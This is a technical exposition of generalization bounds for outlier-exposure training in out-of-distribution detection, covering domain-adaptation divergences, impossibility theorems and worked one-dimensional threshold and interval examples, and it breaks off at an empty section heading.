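# Generalization bounds for outlier exposure when training outliers differ from test outliers

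## Outlier exposure and its two outlier distributions

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. A classifier with ten classes of photograph assigns one of them to every image, often with high confidence, even when the image belongs to none of them. Language models have a similar problem. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe, and cites an earlier finding that a summariser trained on BBC articles often answered CNN articles with the line "All images are copyrighted". A detector can flag such inputs so that the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person.

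Outlier exposure trains a detector on ordinary data together with a set of auxiliary outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), hoping that a detector that has learned to flag the auxiliary outliers would flag other outliers too. The ordinary, or in-distribution, data come from a distribution P, the auxiliary outliers come from A, and the test outliers come from T, which is unknown during training. The theory of outlier exposure concerns what can be proved about the detector's errors on T after training on P and A.

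### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most detectors compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. A common baseline uses the classifier's largest "softmax" probability as the score. The softmax output gives one probability per class, summing to one, and the largest measures the classifier's confidence. The detector accepts inputs whose score reaches the threshold and flags the rest.

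Such a detector, written h, has two error rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution data that it flags. The missed-outlier rate is the share of outliers that it accepts, written R_A(h) on auxiliary outliers and R_T(h) on test outliers. A stricter threshold lowers the missed-outlier rate but raises the false-alarm rate. Flagging every input would reduce the missed-outlier rate to zero but make the detector useless, so theorists usually cap the false-alarm rate at some α and study the lowest missed-outlier rate achievable under that cap.

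Experiments often report two figures, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of outliers that pass as in-distribution when the threshold lets 95% of in-distribution data pass, so lower is better. Hofmann and colleagues describe this choice of threshold as typical. Hendrycks and colleagues used the same name for the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers, so their FPR95 figures are not comparable with most later ones. AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random outlier gets a more outlying score than a random in-distribution input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100% and an uninformative one 50%.

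### The training objective

For a classifier f that gives class c the probability f_c(x), Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

E_P[ −log f_y(x) ] + λ · E_A[ H(U; f(x)) ].

The expectation over P is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when f puts high probability on the correct label y. The expectation over A penalises confidence on auxiliary outliers. U is the uniform distribution over the k classes, and H(U; f(x)) = −(1/k) Σ_c log f_c(x) is the cross-entropy between U and the classifier's output. With ten classes, this penalty reaches its minimum of about 2.30 when every class gets probability 0.1. An output with 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others gives a penalty of about 4.15. Training pushes the largest probability towards 0.1 on A while the classification loss keeps it high on P, and a threshold between the two levels separates inputs from A and P.

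The weight λ was 0.5 in their image experiments and 1.0 in their text experiments. They chose these values using a separate set of validation outliers and did not retune them for each test set. Tuning on T would have leaked information about the test outliers into the choice of λ.

Outlier exposure worked well on outliers it had not seen in training. One experiment fine-tuned a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 80 Million Tiny Images as the training outliers. These images were scraped from the web, and every CIFAR image was removed from them. Average AUROC over the test outlier sets rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it rose from 73.1% to 87.9%. A classifier of house numbers got better at flagging emojis after exposure to photographs of natural scenes. Detection therefore carries over from A to T at least sometimes,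 but unevenly. On CIFAR-100, catching 95% of the outliers still meant false alarms on 38.5% of ordinary images.

### Why the two outlier distributions differ

Benchmark experiments deliberately draw the test outliers from a different distribution than the training outliers. If the test outliers came from the auxiliary set used in training, a good result would not show whether the detector works on unfamiliar inputs.

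In practice, training outliers differ from test outliers mostly because of limits on what people can collect. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of detectors that listen for faults in industrial machines. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but faults are rare, and it is hard to collect a wide variety of them. Translation from a less widely spoken language raises the same difficulty. Even a large collection becomes outdated. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) list the usual reasons why data change between training and use, including biased collection, a changing environment, new measuring equipment and the arrival of new classes, such as foxes in the input to a classifier of cats and dogs. All of these can change the distribution of outliers as easily as that of ordinary data.

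The theoretical papers share the premise that auxiliary outliers may not represent the real ones. In *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) allow the two to differ arbitrarily. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) hold that no auxiliary set can represent every outlier. They illustrate the danger with a two-dimensional example in which the ordinary data form three clusters and the auxiliary outliers come from ten other clusters some distance away. The trained detector overfits those ten clusters and detects only some of the remaining outliers.

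### What a generalization bound covers

A generalization bound is an upper limit on a detector's true error, made up of its error on the training sample and a sampling term that shrinks as the sample grows. The simplest case is a single detector h, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Let R̂_A(h) be the share of m auxiliary training outliers that h misses. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, puts the probability that R_A(h) exceeds R̂_A(h) by ε or more at no more than exp(−2mε²). Setting that expression equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

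R_A(h) ≤ R̂_A(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

With 1,000 outliers and δ = 0.05 the sampling term is about 0.039.

Training breaks the condition that h is chosen before the sample is drawn, because it selects the detector that did best on the sample. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. A poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bullseye, but with enough poor archers, one of them probably will. A bound that holds for all N candidate detectors at once solves this problem, because it also holds for whichever one training selects. The probability that the bound fails for at least one detector is at most N·exp(−2mε²), so the sampling term becomes √( ln(N/δ) / (2m) ).

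The set of candidates is the hypothesis class, H, and it is usually infinite, so a measure of richness has to replace the count N. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points on which its detectors can produce every possible pattern of "accept" and "flag". Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random plus and minus signs attached to a set of points, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains. Written 𝔑_m for the losses of the class on m auxiliary outliers, it gives the standard bound, again with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h in the class:

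R_A(h) ≤ R̂_A(h) + 2𝔑_m + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves a bound of this kind in three steps. It first uses a concentration inequality to show that the largest gap between true and training error over the class stays close to its average. It then applies symmetrization, which compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample from the same distribution and attaches random signs to the differences. Finally, it bounds the average gap by twice the Rademacher complexity.

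*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that a class of yes-or-no detectors has a sampling term that falls like 1/√m if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The bound is informative only when m is much larger than that dimension, which is often not the case for large neural networks. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that such a bound can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly. This is a weakness in the bound on R_A, and fixing it would not help control R_T.

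The reason is that the derivation never uses T. The sample average R̂_A(h) is taken over draws from A, so Hoeffding's inequality ties it to the mean under A. The imaginary second sample in the symmetrization step also comes from A. As m goes to infinity, the sampling term vanishes, and the experimenter learns R_A(h) exactly but nothing about R_T(h). Tamang and colleagues state the general principle that training error converges to true error when the training and test distributions match, but does not accurately reflect it when they differ.

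Bounds for outlier exposure need another term to cover this gap, such as the divergence between A and T used in domain-adaptation theory. In the bound of Wang and colleagues, the sample-size terms shrink as 1/√n for n ordinary examples and 1/√m for m auxiliary outliers, but a multiple of the distance between A and T does not shrink. Yao and colleagues derive a different bound that also has a constant term. Effective training reduces the training error in their bound, but not the error due to the shift from A to T.

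### A one-dimensional example

A one-dimensional example illustrates all this. Let P be uniform on [0, 2] and A uniform on [4, 6]. There are two possible test distributions. The "far" distribution is uniform on [8, 10], beyond the auxiliary outliers, and the "opposite" distribution is uniform on [−4, −2], on the other side of the ordinary data.

A one-sided threshold detector flags x whenever x ≥ t, and an interval detector flags everything outside [a, b]. These hypothesis classes have VC dimensions 1 and 2 respectively, so both are among the easiest to learn.

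In the class of thresholds, any t between 2 and 4 accepts all of P and flags all of A, so its false-alarm rate and R_A are both zero. It also flags every far outlier but accepts every opposite outlier, because those all lie below t. Catching even some opposite outliers requires t < −2, which flags all of P. No choice of training data can help, because the class contains no useful detector for opposite outliers.

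The interval detector that accepts exactly [0, 2] makes no error on P, A, far or opposite. But training on P and A does not favor it, because any interval [a, b] with a ≤ 0 and 2 ≤ b ≤ 4 has zero error on both, however negative a is. With a = −3 the detector misses half of the opposite outliers, and with a = −5 it misses all of them.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | R_A | R_T, far | R_T, opposite |
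|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, t = 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold, t = 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold, t = −4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interval [0, 2] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interval [−3, 3] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Interval [−5, 3] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the detector's outlier score increases with x, the threshold that accepts 95% of P is t = 1.9. On far outliers, FPR95 is then 0% and AUROC is 100%. On opposite outliers, FPR95 is 100% and AUROC is 0%. If the score is instead the distance from 1, the middle of P, AUROC is 100% on both.

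The finite-class bound applies to this example if a and b are restricted to whole numbers from −5 to 10 with a < b, which leaves 120 intervals. With 1,000 points drawn from each of P and A, exactly 18 intervals make no training error, unless the sample is very unusual. With δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees R_A ≤ 0.062 for each of them. Increasing the number of auxiliary outliers to 100,000 tightens this to 0.0062, but the same 18 intervals still make no training error. All 18 catch every far outlier, but on opposite outliers nine miss none, three miss half and six miss all.

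The shape of the classes protects against missing far outliers. An interval that covers part of P and extends beyond 8 must also cover all of [4, 6], so it misses the auxiliary outliers as well as far ones. A detector that flags only inputs between 3 and 7 belongs to neither class. It also makes no error on P or A, but it misses all far and opposite outliers.

Some upper bounds on R_T(h) are computed only from samples of P and A and must hold for every T. Such a bound cannot depend on whether T is far or opposite, because the samples look the same in both cases. For the interval [−5, 3], the only bound that holds for opposite outliers is 1, the largest possible error. The bound is therefore vacuous even when T is far and the detector misses no outliers. A tighter bound requires an assumption that relates T to A, or some data from T.

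On a line, an experimenter can do very well without auxiliary outliers by picking the tightest interval around the ordinary data. The interval from the smallest to the largest of 1,000 ordinary points has an expected false-alarm rate of about 0.2% and catches both kinds of outlier. The counterpart for images is to estimate the density of P and flag images where it is low, which fits the definition of an outlier that Hofmann and colleagues adopt. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this with PixelCNN++, a neural network that estimates the density of images. After training on CIFAR-10 photographs, it tended to give pictures of house numbers a higher density than the photographs themselves, and its AUROC was 15.8%, far worse than guessing. Fine-tuning with outlier exposure raised the AUROC to 75.8%.

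## The domain-adaptation bound applied to outliers

Domain adaptation theory provides a term for the gap between A and T. The theory covers classifiers trained on one distribution of inputs, the source domain, and used on another, the target domain. A typical case is a spam filter trained on existing users' email and then given to a new user. In outlier exposure, both domains contain ordinary data, along with auxiliary outliers in the source domain and test outliers in the target domain.

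### The general bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a source domain Q and a target domain Q′. Write err_Q(h) for the share of inputs from Q that h labels wrongly. For every h in the class H,

err_Q′(h) ≤ err_Q(h) + ½ d_HΔH(Q, Q′) + λ.

The last term, λ, is the smallest value of err_Q(g) + err_Q′(g) over all g in H. If λ is large, no detector in the class has low error on both domains.

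The middle term measures how differently the two domains look to the class. Its simpler relative is the H-divergence. Let C_h be the acceptance region of h, meaning the set of inputs that h accepts. Then

d_H(Q, Q′) = 2 sup_h |Q(C_h) − Q′(C_h)|,

where "sup" stands for the largest value over the class, or the limit if no detector attains it. The H-divergence runs from 0 to 2, so half of it runs from 0 to 1. The HΔH-divergence has the same form, but it compares the domains on disagreement regions, the sets of inputs on which two detectors h and h′ give different answers.

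Let h* be the detector that attains λ. Wherever h is wrong, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so err_Q′(h) is at most err_Q′(h*) plus the probability under Q′ that h and h* disagree. Replacing Q′ by Q in that probability changes it by at most ½ d_HΔH. Under Q, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which has probability at most err_Q(h) + err_Q(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) gave a first version that used the full H-divergence instead of d_HΔH, but the proof compares the domains on disagreement regions, which need not be acceptance regions of any detector in H.

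Taking the largest difference over all sets, rather than only sets from H, would give the total variation distance. Ben-David and colleagues avoid it because nobody can estimate it from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it counts differences on sets that the class cannot represent. Suppose A is uniform on [4, 6] and T is uniform on every other strip of width 0.01 within that range. Half of A's probability lies outside those strips, so the largest difference over all sets is 0.5. An interval covers strips and gaps almost equally, so the largest difference over intervals is only 0.005.

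Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, generalise the divergence to other loss functions. Their discrepancy distance is the largest change, between Q and Q′, in the average loss of one member of H measured against another. For errors that are simply right or wrong, it equals ½ d_HΔH. Writing q and q′ for the best detectors in H on the source and the target, their bound is

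err_Q′(h) ≤ err_Q′(q′) + Q(h ≠ q) + disc(Q, Q′) + Q(q ≠ q′).

The bound of Mansour and colleagues can be much tighter than the bound with λ, though neither is always tighter. If H contains a single detector with an error of 0.2 on both domains, the discrepancy is zero and the bound of Mansour and colleagues gives 0.2, which is exact. The bound with λ gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 because it includes the same error three times. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the newer bound as a stronger but closely related version of the old one.

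### One label for every outlier

To apply the general bound, let the source be an equal mixture of P and A, and the target an equal mixture of P and T. On any region, half of the source probability and half of the target probability come from P, so those parts cancel when one subtracts one from the other. The false-alarm rate F(h) also appears on both sides and cancels. Doubling what remains gives

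R_T(h) ≤ R_A(h) + sup_D |T(D) − A(D)| + 2λ,

where D ranges over disagreement regions and 2λ is the smallest value of 2F(g) + R_A(g) + R_T(g) in the class.

A direct argument does better, because every outlier has the same correct label. A detector misses an outlier exactly when the outlier falls in its acceptance region, so R_A(h) = A(C_h) and R_T(h) = T(C_h). Therefore

R_T(h) = A(C_h) + [T(C_h) − A(C_h)]
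≤ R_A(h) + sup_g [T(C_g) − A(C_g)],

with g ranging over H. This is the one-class bound. It has no λ, and it compares A and T on acceptance regions alone. Putting absolute value bars around the difference turns the last term into ½ d_H(A, T), which can only make the bound looser.

The bound from Mansour and colleagues takes the same form when the class contains the correct labelling. On outliers, the correct labelling is "flag everything". It makes no error on A or T, so λ is zero, and another detector disagrees with it exactly on that detector's acceptance region. Their bound loses its advantage over the older one here.

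Adding the sampling terms for m auxiliary outliers gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T(h) ≤ R̂_A(h) + 2𝔑_m + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ) + ½ d_H(A, T).

In the striped example, a detector from the interval class that misses 1% of A misses at most 1.5% of T. The bound is useful there because T differs from A only at a scale too fine for intervals to separate them.

### The divergence in the one-dimensional example

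In the running example, P is uniform on [0, 2] and A on [4, 6], and the test outliers are either "far", on [8, 10], or "opposite", on [−4, −2]. Suppose the test outliers are far and the detectors are thresholds, which flag x ≥ t. A threshold of 7 accepts all of A and none of the far outliers, so its acceptance rates on the two differ by 1 and ½ d_H(A, T) = 1. For a detector with no error on A, the bound is then R_T(h) ≤ 1, which is vacuous, even though every threshold between 2 and 4 flags all far outliers.

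The threshold at 7 is a poor detector that training would never select. The difference it produces is also harmless, because it accepts a larger share of A than of T. Keeping the sign of the difference prevents such cases from loosening the bound. Far outliers lie to the right of all auxiliary outliers, so no threshold accepts a larger share of the far ones. The signed supremum is therefore zero, and the bound becomes R_T(h) ≤ R_A(h).

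For intervals, even the signed difference reaches 1, because the interval [7, 11] accepts every far outlier and no auxiliary one. This interval is also useless, this time because it flags all of P.

Opposite outliers give a difference of 1 for both classes, and the pessimism is justified there. The term 2λ in the general bound still differs between the two classes. With intervals it is zero, since [0, 2] makes no error on P, A or T, and the difficulty is finding that interval. With thresholds it is 1, since no threshold classifies both P and the opposite outliers correctly. The general bound then reaches 2, while the one-class bound stays at 1.

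### Comparing only good detectors

Detectors such as [7, 11] enter the supremum although they do badly on the training data. A localized discrepancy leaves them out. Let H(α, β) contain the detectors in H with a false-alarm rate of at most α and a missed-outlier rate on A of at most β. For any h in this smaller class, the one-class proof gives

R_T(h) ≤ R_A(h) + sup_g [T(C_g) − A(C_g)], with g ranging over H(α, β).

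This restores the bound for far outliers. Any interval that accepts part of P and some far outliers also accepts all of A. So for any α and β below 1, no interval in H(α, β) accepts any far outlier, and R_T(h) ≤ R_A(h) ≤ β.

The restriction does not help with opposite outliers. The interval [−5, 3] accepts all of them, yet it makes no error on P or A, so it belongs to H(α, β) however small α and β are. The table shows the divergence before and after each refinement, next to the worst missed-outlier rate on T among detectors with no error on P or A.

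| Class and test outliers | ½ d_H(A, T) | Signed difference | Localized, α = β = 0 | Worst actual R_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, far | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thresholds, opposite | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals, far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intervals, opposite | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns agree by construction, because at α = β = 0 the localized term equals the worst missed-outlier rate among detectors that look perfect in training. This term is as tight as possible for the class as a whole, but showing that it is small requires an assumption linking A, T and H, such as a limit on the outlier transfer exponent.

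One such assumption concerns the features a detector uses. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red and tested on photographs where it is yellow. If the hypothesis class includes functions that depend on that pixel, it can separate the two domains perfectly, so the discrepancy is maximal, even though nobody expects a real classifier to fail. They argue that the discrepancy is almost never small in the cases people care about.

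Their alternative considers only hypotheses that depend on at most k of n features. If training and test inputs have the same distribution on the features that the learned hypothesis and the true labelling depend on, low training error carries over to the test inputs, even if the other features change distribution. The number of samples needed grows with k log n, so having many irrelevant features increases it only a little.

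For example, give each input a second coordinate y, equal to 0 on P and A. Let the test outliers T have the same x-values as A but y = 1. A detector that uses only x has the same missed-outlier rate on A and T. But a detector that accepts x ≤ 3 when y = 0 and x > 3 when y = 1 makes no error on P or A and misses every outlier in T. The guarantee therefore depends on which features the learned detector uses. It still requires an assumption about T, that A and T match on those features, but this is weaker than assuming overall similarity.

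Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, object that the usual distance depends on the size of the hypothesis class, which makes it loose for very large neural networks. They divide the input space into K cells such that the loss varies by at most ε within a cell, then compare only the fraction of each sample in each cell. For the threshold t = 3, two cells meeting at 3 give ε = 0. Far outliers fall in the same cell as the auxiliary ones, so the distance is zero, while opposite outliers all fall in the other cell, so the distance is 2, its maximum. However, this approach adds a sampling term that grows with K, and computing the distance requires a sample of test inputs.

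### Why outlier exposure cannot estimate the divergence

In ordinary domain adaptation, the experimenter has labelled inputs from the source and unlabelled inputs from the target. Those are enough to estimate the divergence, because its definition involves only inputs. Ben-David and colleagues prove that with m′ unlabelled inputs from each domain and a class of VC dimension d, one can replace the true HΔH-divergence in the bound by its value on the samples, at the cost of an extra term

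4 √( (2d ln(2m′) + ln(2/δ)) / m′ ).

For thresholds, which have VC dimension d = 1, the bound's sampling-error term at δ = 0.05 is about 0.55 with 1,000 inputs per domain and 0.067 with 100,000. With d = 1,000,000 and a million inputs per domain, the term is about 22. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for large networks even when target data are available.

One can approximate the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the best classifier in the class has an error of e on equal-sized samples from the two domains, the divergence is 2(1 − 2e). It ranges from 0, when the best classifier does no better than chance, to 2, when it makes no errors.

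Ben-David and colleagues tried this in 2006 on a program that labels words by part of speech. The program learned from 100 labelled sentences of the *Wall Street Journal* and then labelled biomedical abstracts. They used 500,000 unlabelled words from each domain to estimate the divergence under three ways of representing the words.

| Representation | Training loss | Estimated divergence (maximum 2) | Error on biomedical text |
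|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

With the original features, a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of text apart with about 5% error. This puts half the divergence at about 0.90, yet the program still labelled three quarters of the biomedical words correctly. A random projection made the domains harder to tell apart, but it also obscured information needed for the task. Structural correspondence learning, which describes features by how often they occur with features common to both domains, kept both the divergence and the training error low and gave the lowest error on the biomedical text. The comparison is only a rough test of the theory, because the estimates are approximations and the theorem covers two labels rather than a full set of word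 types. It does show that the error can be moderate even when the divergence is close to its maximum.

Outlier exposure has no counterpart to the unlabelled biomedical text. Tamang and colleagues class problems where the test distribution is entirely unknown as domain generalization, and outlier exposure is closer to that than to domain adaptation. An experimenter can estimate the divergence between A and a benchmark set of outliers, but the estimate applies only to that benchmark.

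Localizing the discrepancy does not solve this problem, because the supremum still involves T. An experimenter can check from training data which detectors satisfy the limits α and β, since these involve only P and A. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) points out that even in standard domain adaptation, there is no way to estimate the local discrepancies used in some earlier analyses, so the resulting bounds are of little use to an algorithm.

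With target inputs, the experimenter could also give more weight to auxiliary outliers that resemble the test outliers. Mansour and colleagues derive the weights that minimise the discrepancy. They also prove that if a region that the class can single out contains target points but no source points, the discrepancy is at least the share of target points in that region, whatever the weights. Far outliers lie entirely in such a region, so reweighting A cannot bring the discrepancy between the two outlier distributions below 1.

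### When test outliers can be anywhere

Without any restriction on T, only a detector that flags every input has a guarantee on R_T(h). Any other detector h accepts some region, and T may lie entirely inside that region, so R_T(h) can be 1.

Some of these test distributions overlap with P, and then no amount of data helps. Suppose T is uniform on [1, 3], so that half of it coincides with ordinary data. A detector with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% can flag a total length of at most 0.1 within [0, 2]. It therefore accepts at least 90% of [1, 2] and misses at least 45% of the test outliers. If T equals P, it misses at least 95%.

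Suppose instead that T avoids the support of P, the region where ordinary data can occur. The detector that accepts exactly that region has no false alarms and misses no outliers, whatever T is. It needs no auxiliary outliers, so the remaining problem is to learn the support from a finite sample. In the running example, the tightest interval around 1,000 ordinary points approximated the support well, but only because the support was an interval.

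The task can be much harder when the support of P is scattered. Divide [0, 2] into 10,000 cells and let P be uniform on 5,000 of them, chosen at random. A sample of 1,000 points reaches about 906 different cells, so about 82% of P lies in unsampled cells. A detector that flags every unsampled cell therefore has a false-alarm rate of about 82%. To lower this to 5%, it has to accept about 94% of the unsampled cells, because the sample can't distinguish those in the support from the empty ones. It then misses about 94% of test outliers spread evenly over the empty cells, and all outliers from a T concentrated on the empty cells it accepts. Auxiliary outliers from [4, 6] provide no information about which cells in [0, 2] are empty.

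With 100,000 ordinary points, the sample would almost certainly reach every cell of the support, so flagging the untouched cells would work perfectly. But a finer grid would bring the problem back. Ben-David and Urner prove a similar result for domain adaptation in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. Even under very strong assumptions about how the source and target are related, the total sample size needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of that sample can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to obtain in domain adaptation but unavailable in outlier exposure.

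### The impossibility theorems

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that people commonly make when a learner has labelled source data and unlabelled target data:

- the source and target inputs have similar distributions;
- some classifier in the class has low error on both domains;
- an input has the same label probabilities in both domains, an assumption known as covariate shift.

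They prove that if either of the first two assumptions is dropped, no algorithm without target labels is guaranteed to succeed, even if the other two assumptions hold. Assuming covariate shift, as many methods do, therefore cannot replace similarity between the source and target inputs. They also construct pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data in which reweighting the source data greatly improves the result on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

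The running example fits this pattern. With intervals and opposite outliers, [0, 2] has no error on either domain and every input keeps its label, so the second and third assumptions hold, but the inputs are dissimilar and training can fail completely. The second assumption is less necessary with outliers. In general, target inputs may be so close to source inputs that the class cannot separate them, yet have the opposite labels. Outliers always have the label "flag", so the one-class bound limits R_T in terms of R_A without assuming that a good detector exists. A good detector must still exist for R_A and the false-alarm rate to be low together.

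In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study a learner trained only on ordinary data. They call detection learnable if some algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best detector in the class as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every permitted combination of ordinary data and outliers. The share of outliers among the test inputs, π, is unknown.

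The central tool of Fang and colleagues is a condition that learning requires. The training sample is the same whatever π is, so one detector has to be nearly optimal for every π. It must therefore have nearly the fewest false alarms possible in the class, which matters when outliers are very rare, and also miss nearly as few outliers as possible, which matters when they are very common. Thresholds violate this condition if P and T are both uniform on [0, 2]. Some thresholds have no false alarms and others miss no outliers, but at π = 0.5 every threshold has a total error of 0.5. Since unrestricted test distributions include such cases, Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable for any class with at least two detectors that differ in what they accept.

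They then require that the supports of P and T do not overlap. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold: the class has a finite VC dimension, every input is flagged by at least one detector, and there is no finite limit on how many inputs a detector can accept. Detectors that accept only the inputs inside an interval meet all three conditions. Let P be uniform on the union of [0, 1] and [2, 3], and let half of the test inputs be outliers. If the outliers lie in [5, 6], the interval [0, 3] makes no error. If they lie in the gap, between 1.2 and 1.8, the same interval misses all of them and has a total error of 0.5, while [0, 1] would have an error of 0.25. The learner gets the same data in both cases. To do well in the first case, it has to accept almost all of P, and any interval that does so also covers the gap.

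Some positive results require very rich hypothesis classes. One assumes that the number of possible inputs is finite, there is one ordinary class, and H contains the detector that accepts everything. Under these assumptions and the same condition on flagging, detection with separate supports is learnable if and only if H contains every possible detector except perhaps the one that flags everything. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection with separate supports is learnable exactly when the number of inputs is finite. Digital images meet this requirement, but a 32-by-32-pixel colour image with 256 levels per channel has about 10^7398 possible values, so learnability in this sense gives no usable sample size.

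Detection can also be unlearnable when detectors are judged by AUROC instead of by errors. If any input can receive the lowest rank, and comparisons between pairs of inputs have a finite VC dimension d, then detection with separate supports is not learnable when there are at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7) possible inputs. For d = 10, with natural logarithms, this threshold is below 1,500 inputs.

A more favourable theorem limits the possible ordinary distributions to a finite list, on the grounds that researchers work with a finite number of datasets. On a bounded input space, detection is then learnable if and only if, for each P on the list, some single detector is nearly optimal on P and on every T that may accompany it. The error approaches the optimum at a rate close to 1/√n. If P is known to be uniform on [0, 2] and T avoids that range, a detector that accepts exactly the points in [0,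 2] satisfies the condition. The result depends heavily on the finite list, because an algorithm that knows the list only has to recognise which P produced the sample.

The negative results are also due in part to requiring one rate across all cases. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish this uniform learnability from non-uniform learnability and show that several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition. In the grid example, enough ordinary data reveal the support for any fixed grid, but no single sample size is enough for all grids.

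Wang and colleagues present outlier exposure as a way to weaken the strong conditions that Fang and colleagues found necessary. Auxiliary outliers can do this only if T is related to A. In the example with the gap, adding any number of auxiliary outliers from [4, 6] trains the learner to flag that range, but the training data are the same whether the test outliers lie in [5, 6] or in the gap. An interval that accepts nearly all of P still misses every outlier in the gap.

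## The disagreement bound and the case for diverse outliers

An experimenter could cover the gap in that example by collecting auxiliary outliers from more places. Yao and colleagues support this approach with a bound on a detector's error on the test data, which they argue is lower when the auxiliary set is more diverse. Their method, diverseMix, adds variety by blending auxiliary outliers with one another.

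### The five terms of the bound

As before, the source Q is a mixture of P and A, and the target Q′ is a mixture of P and T. If each mixture is split equally, a detector's error on the test data is half its false-alarm rate plus half its missed-outlier rate on T.

The bound uses two sets of ideal detectors. H*_A contains the detectors in H with the lowest error on Q, and H*_T contains those with the lowest error on Q′. Let g be a member of H*_A and g′ a member of H*_T. If h is wrong about a test input, then h disagrees with g, or g disagrees with g′, or g′ is wrong too. Therefore

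err_Q′(h) ≤ Q′(h ≠ g) + Q′(g ≠ g′) + err_Q′(g′).

The first term on the right is a probability under the test distribution. To relate it to the training data, replace Q′ by Q. The contributions from P cancel, so the replacement changes the probability by at most

Δ(h, g) = ½ ∫ |t(x) − a(x)| dx,

where t and a are the densities of T and A, and the integral covers only the inputs on which h and g disagree. As in the proof of the general bound, h and g disagree under Q with probability at most err_Q(h) + err_Q(g). Taking the worst g in H*_A for the disagreement with g′ gives

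err_Q′(h) ≤ err_Q(h) + Δ(h, g) + sup Q′(g* ≠ g′) + err_Q(g) + err_Q′(g′),

with g* ranging over H*_A. The last step replaces err_Q(h) by the error on M training inputs and adds the usual sampling terms. The result has the five parts of Yao and colleagues' Theorem 1.

| Term | Expression | When it is small |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical error | Error of h on the training sample | h fits the training data |
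| Reducible error | Δ(h, g) | h agrees with g wherever A and T differ in density |
| Distribution-shift error | sup Q′(g* ≠ g′) | Every ideal training detector also suits the test data |
| Complexity | 2𝔑_M + √( ln(1/δ) / (2M) ) | The sample is large for the richness of the class |
| Constant | err_Q(g) + err_Q′(g′) | H contains good detectors for both mixtures |

The shift term compares only ideal detectors, which excludes useless ones such as the interval [7, 11], whereas the HΔH-divergence compares every pair in the class. If h has no error on Q, choosing g = h makes the reducible error zero. When some detector also has no error on Q′, only the shift term and the sampling terms remain, and the shift term equals half the localized discrepancy at α = β = 0. In the running example with intervals, the shift term is therefore 0 for far outliers and 0.5 for opposite outliers.

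The constant contributes to the bound when the class is poor. With thresholds and opposite outliers, any threshold between 2 and 4 is ideal for training, but no threshold has an error below 0.5 on the test mixture. The detectors that reach 0.5 either accept everything in P and T or flag everything in both. The constant is 0.5 for both groups, but the shift term is 0 if g′ comes from the first group and 1 if it comes from the second, so the total is 0.5 or 1.5. The smaller total is correct here, but an experimenter who doesn't know T can't choose g′ to get it.

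Low training error alone does not make the second term small, although the name "reducible" suggests that training takes care of it. Suppose A consists of 100 equally common classes of outlier and T is one of them. A detector h that handles P and the other 99 classes correctly but misses this class has a training error of 0.005. The reducible error is 0.495, because T is 100 times as dense as A on the inputs where h disagrees with the ideal detector g. The shift term is zero, so the bound adds up to 0.5, which is also the true error. Including a class of outliers in A can therefore still leave a large risk if that class is rare in A. A limit on the density ratio between T and A would control this risk.

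### The shift term without a restricted class

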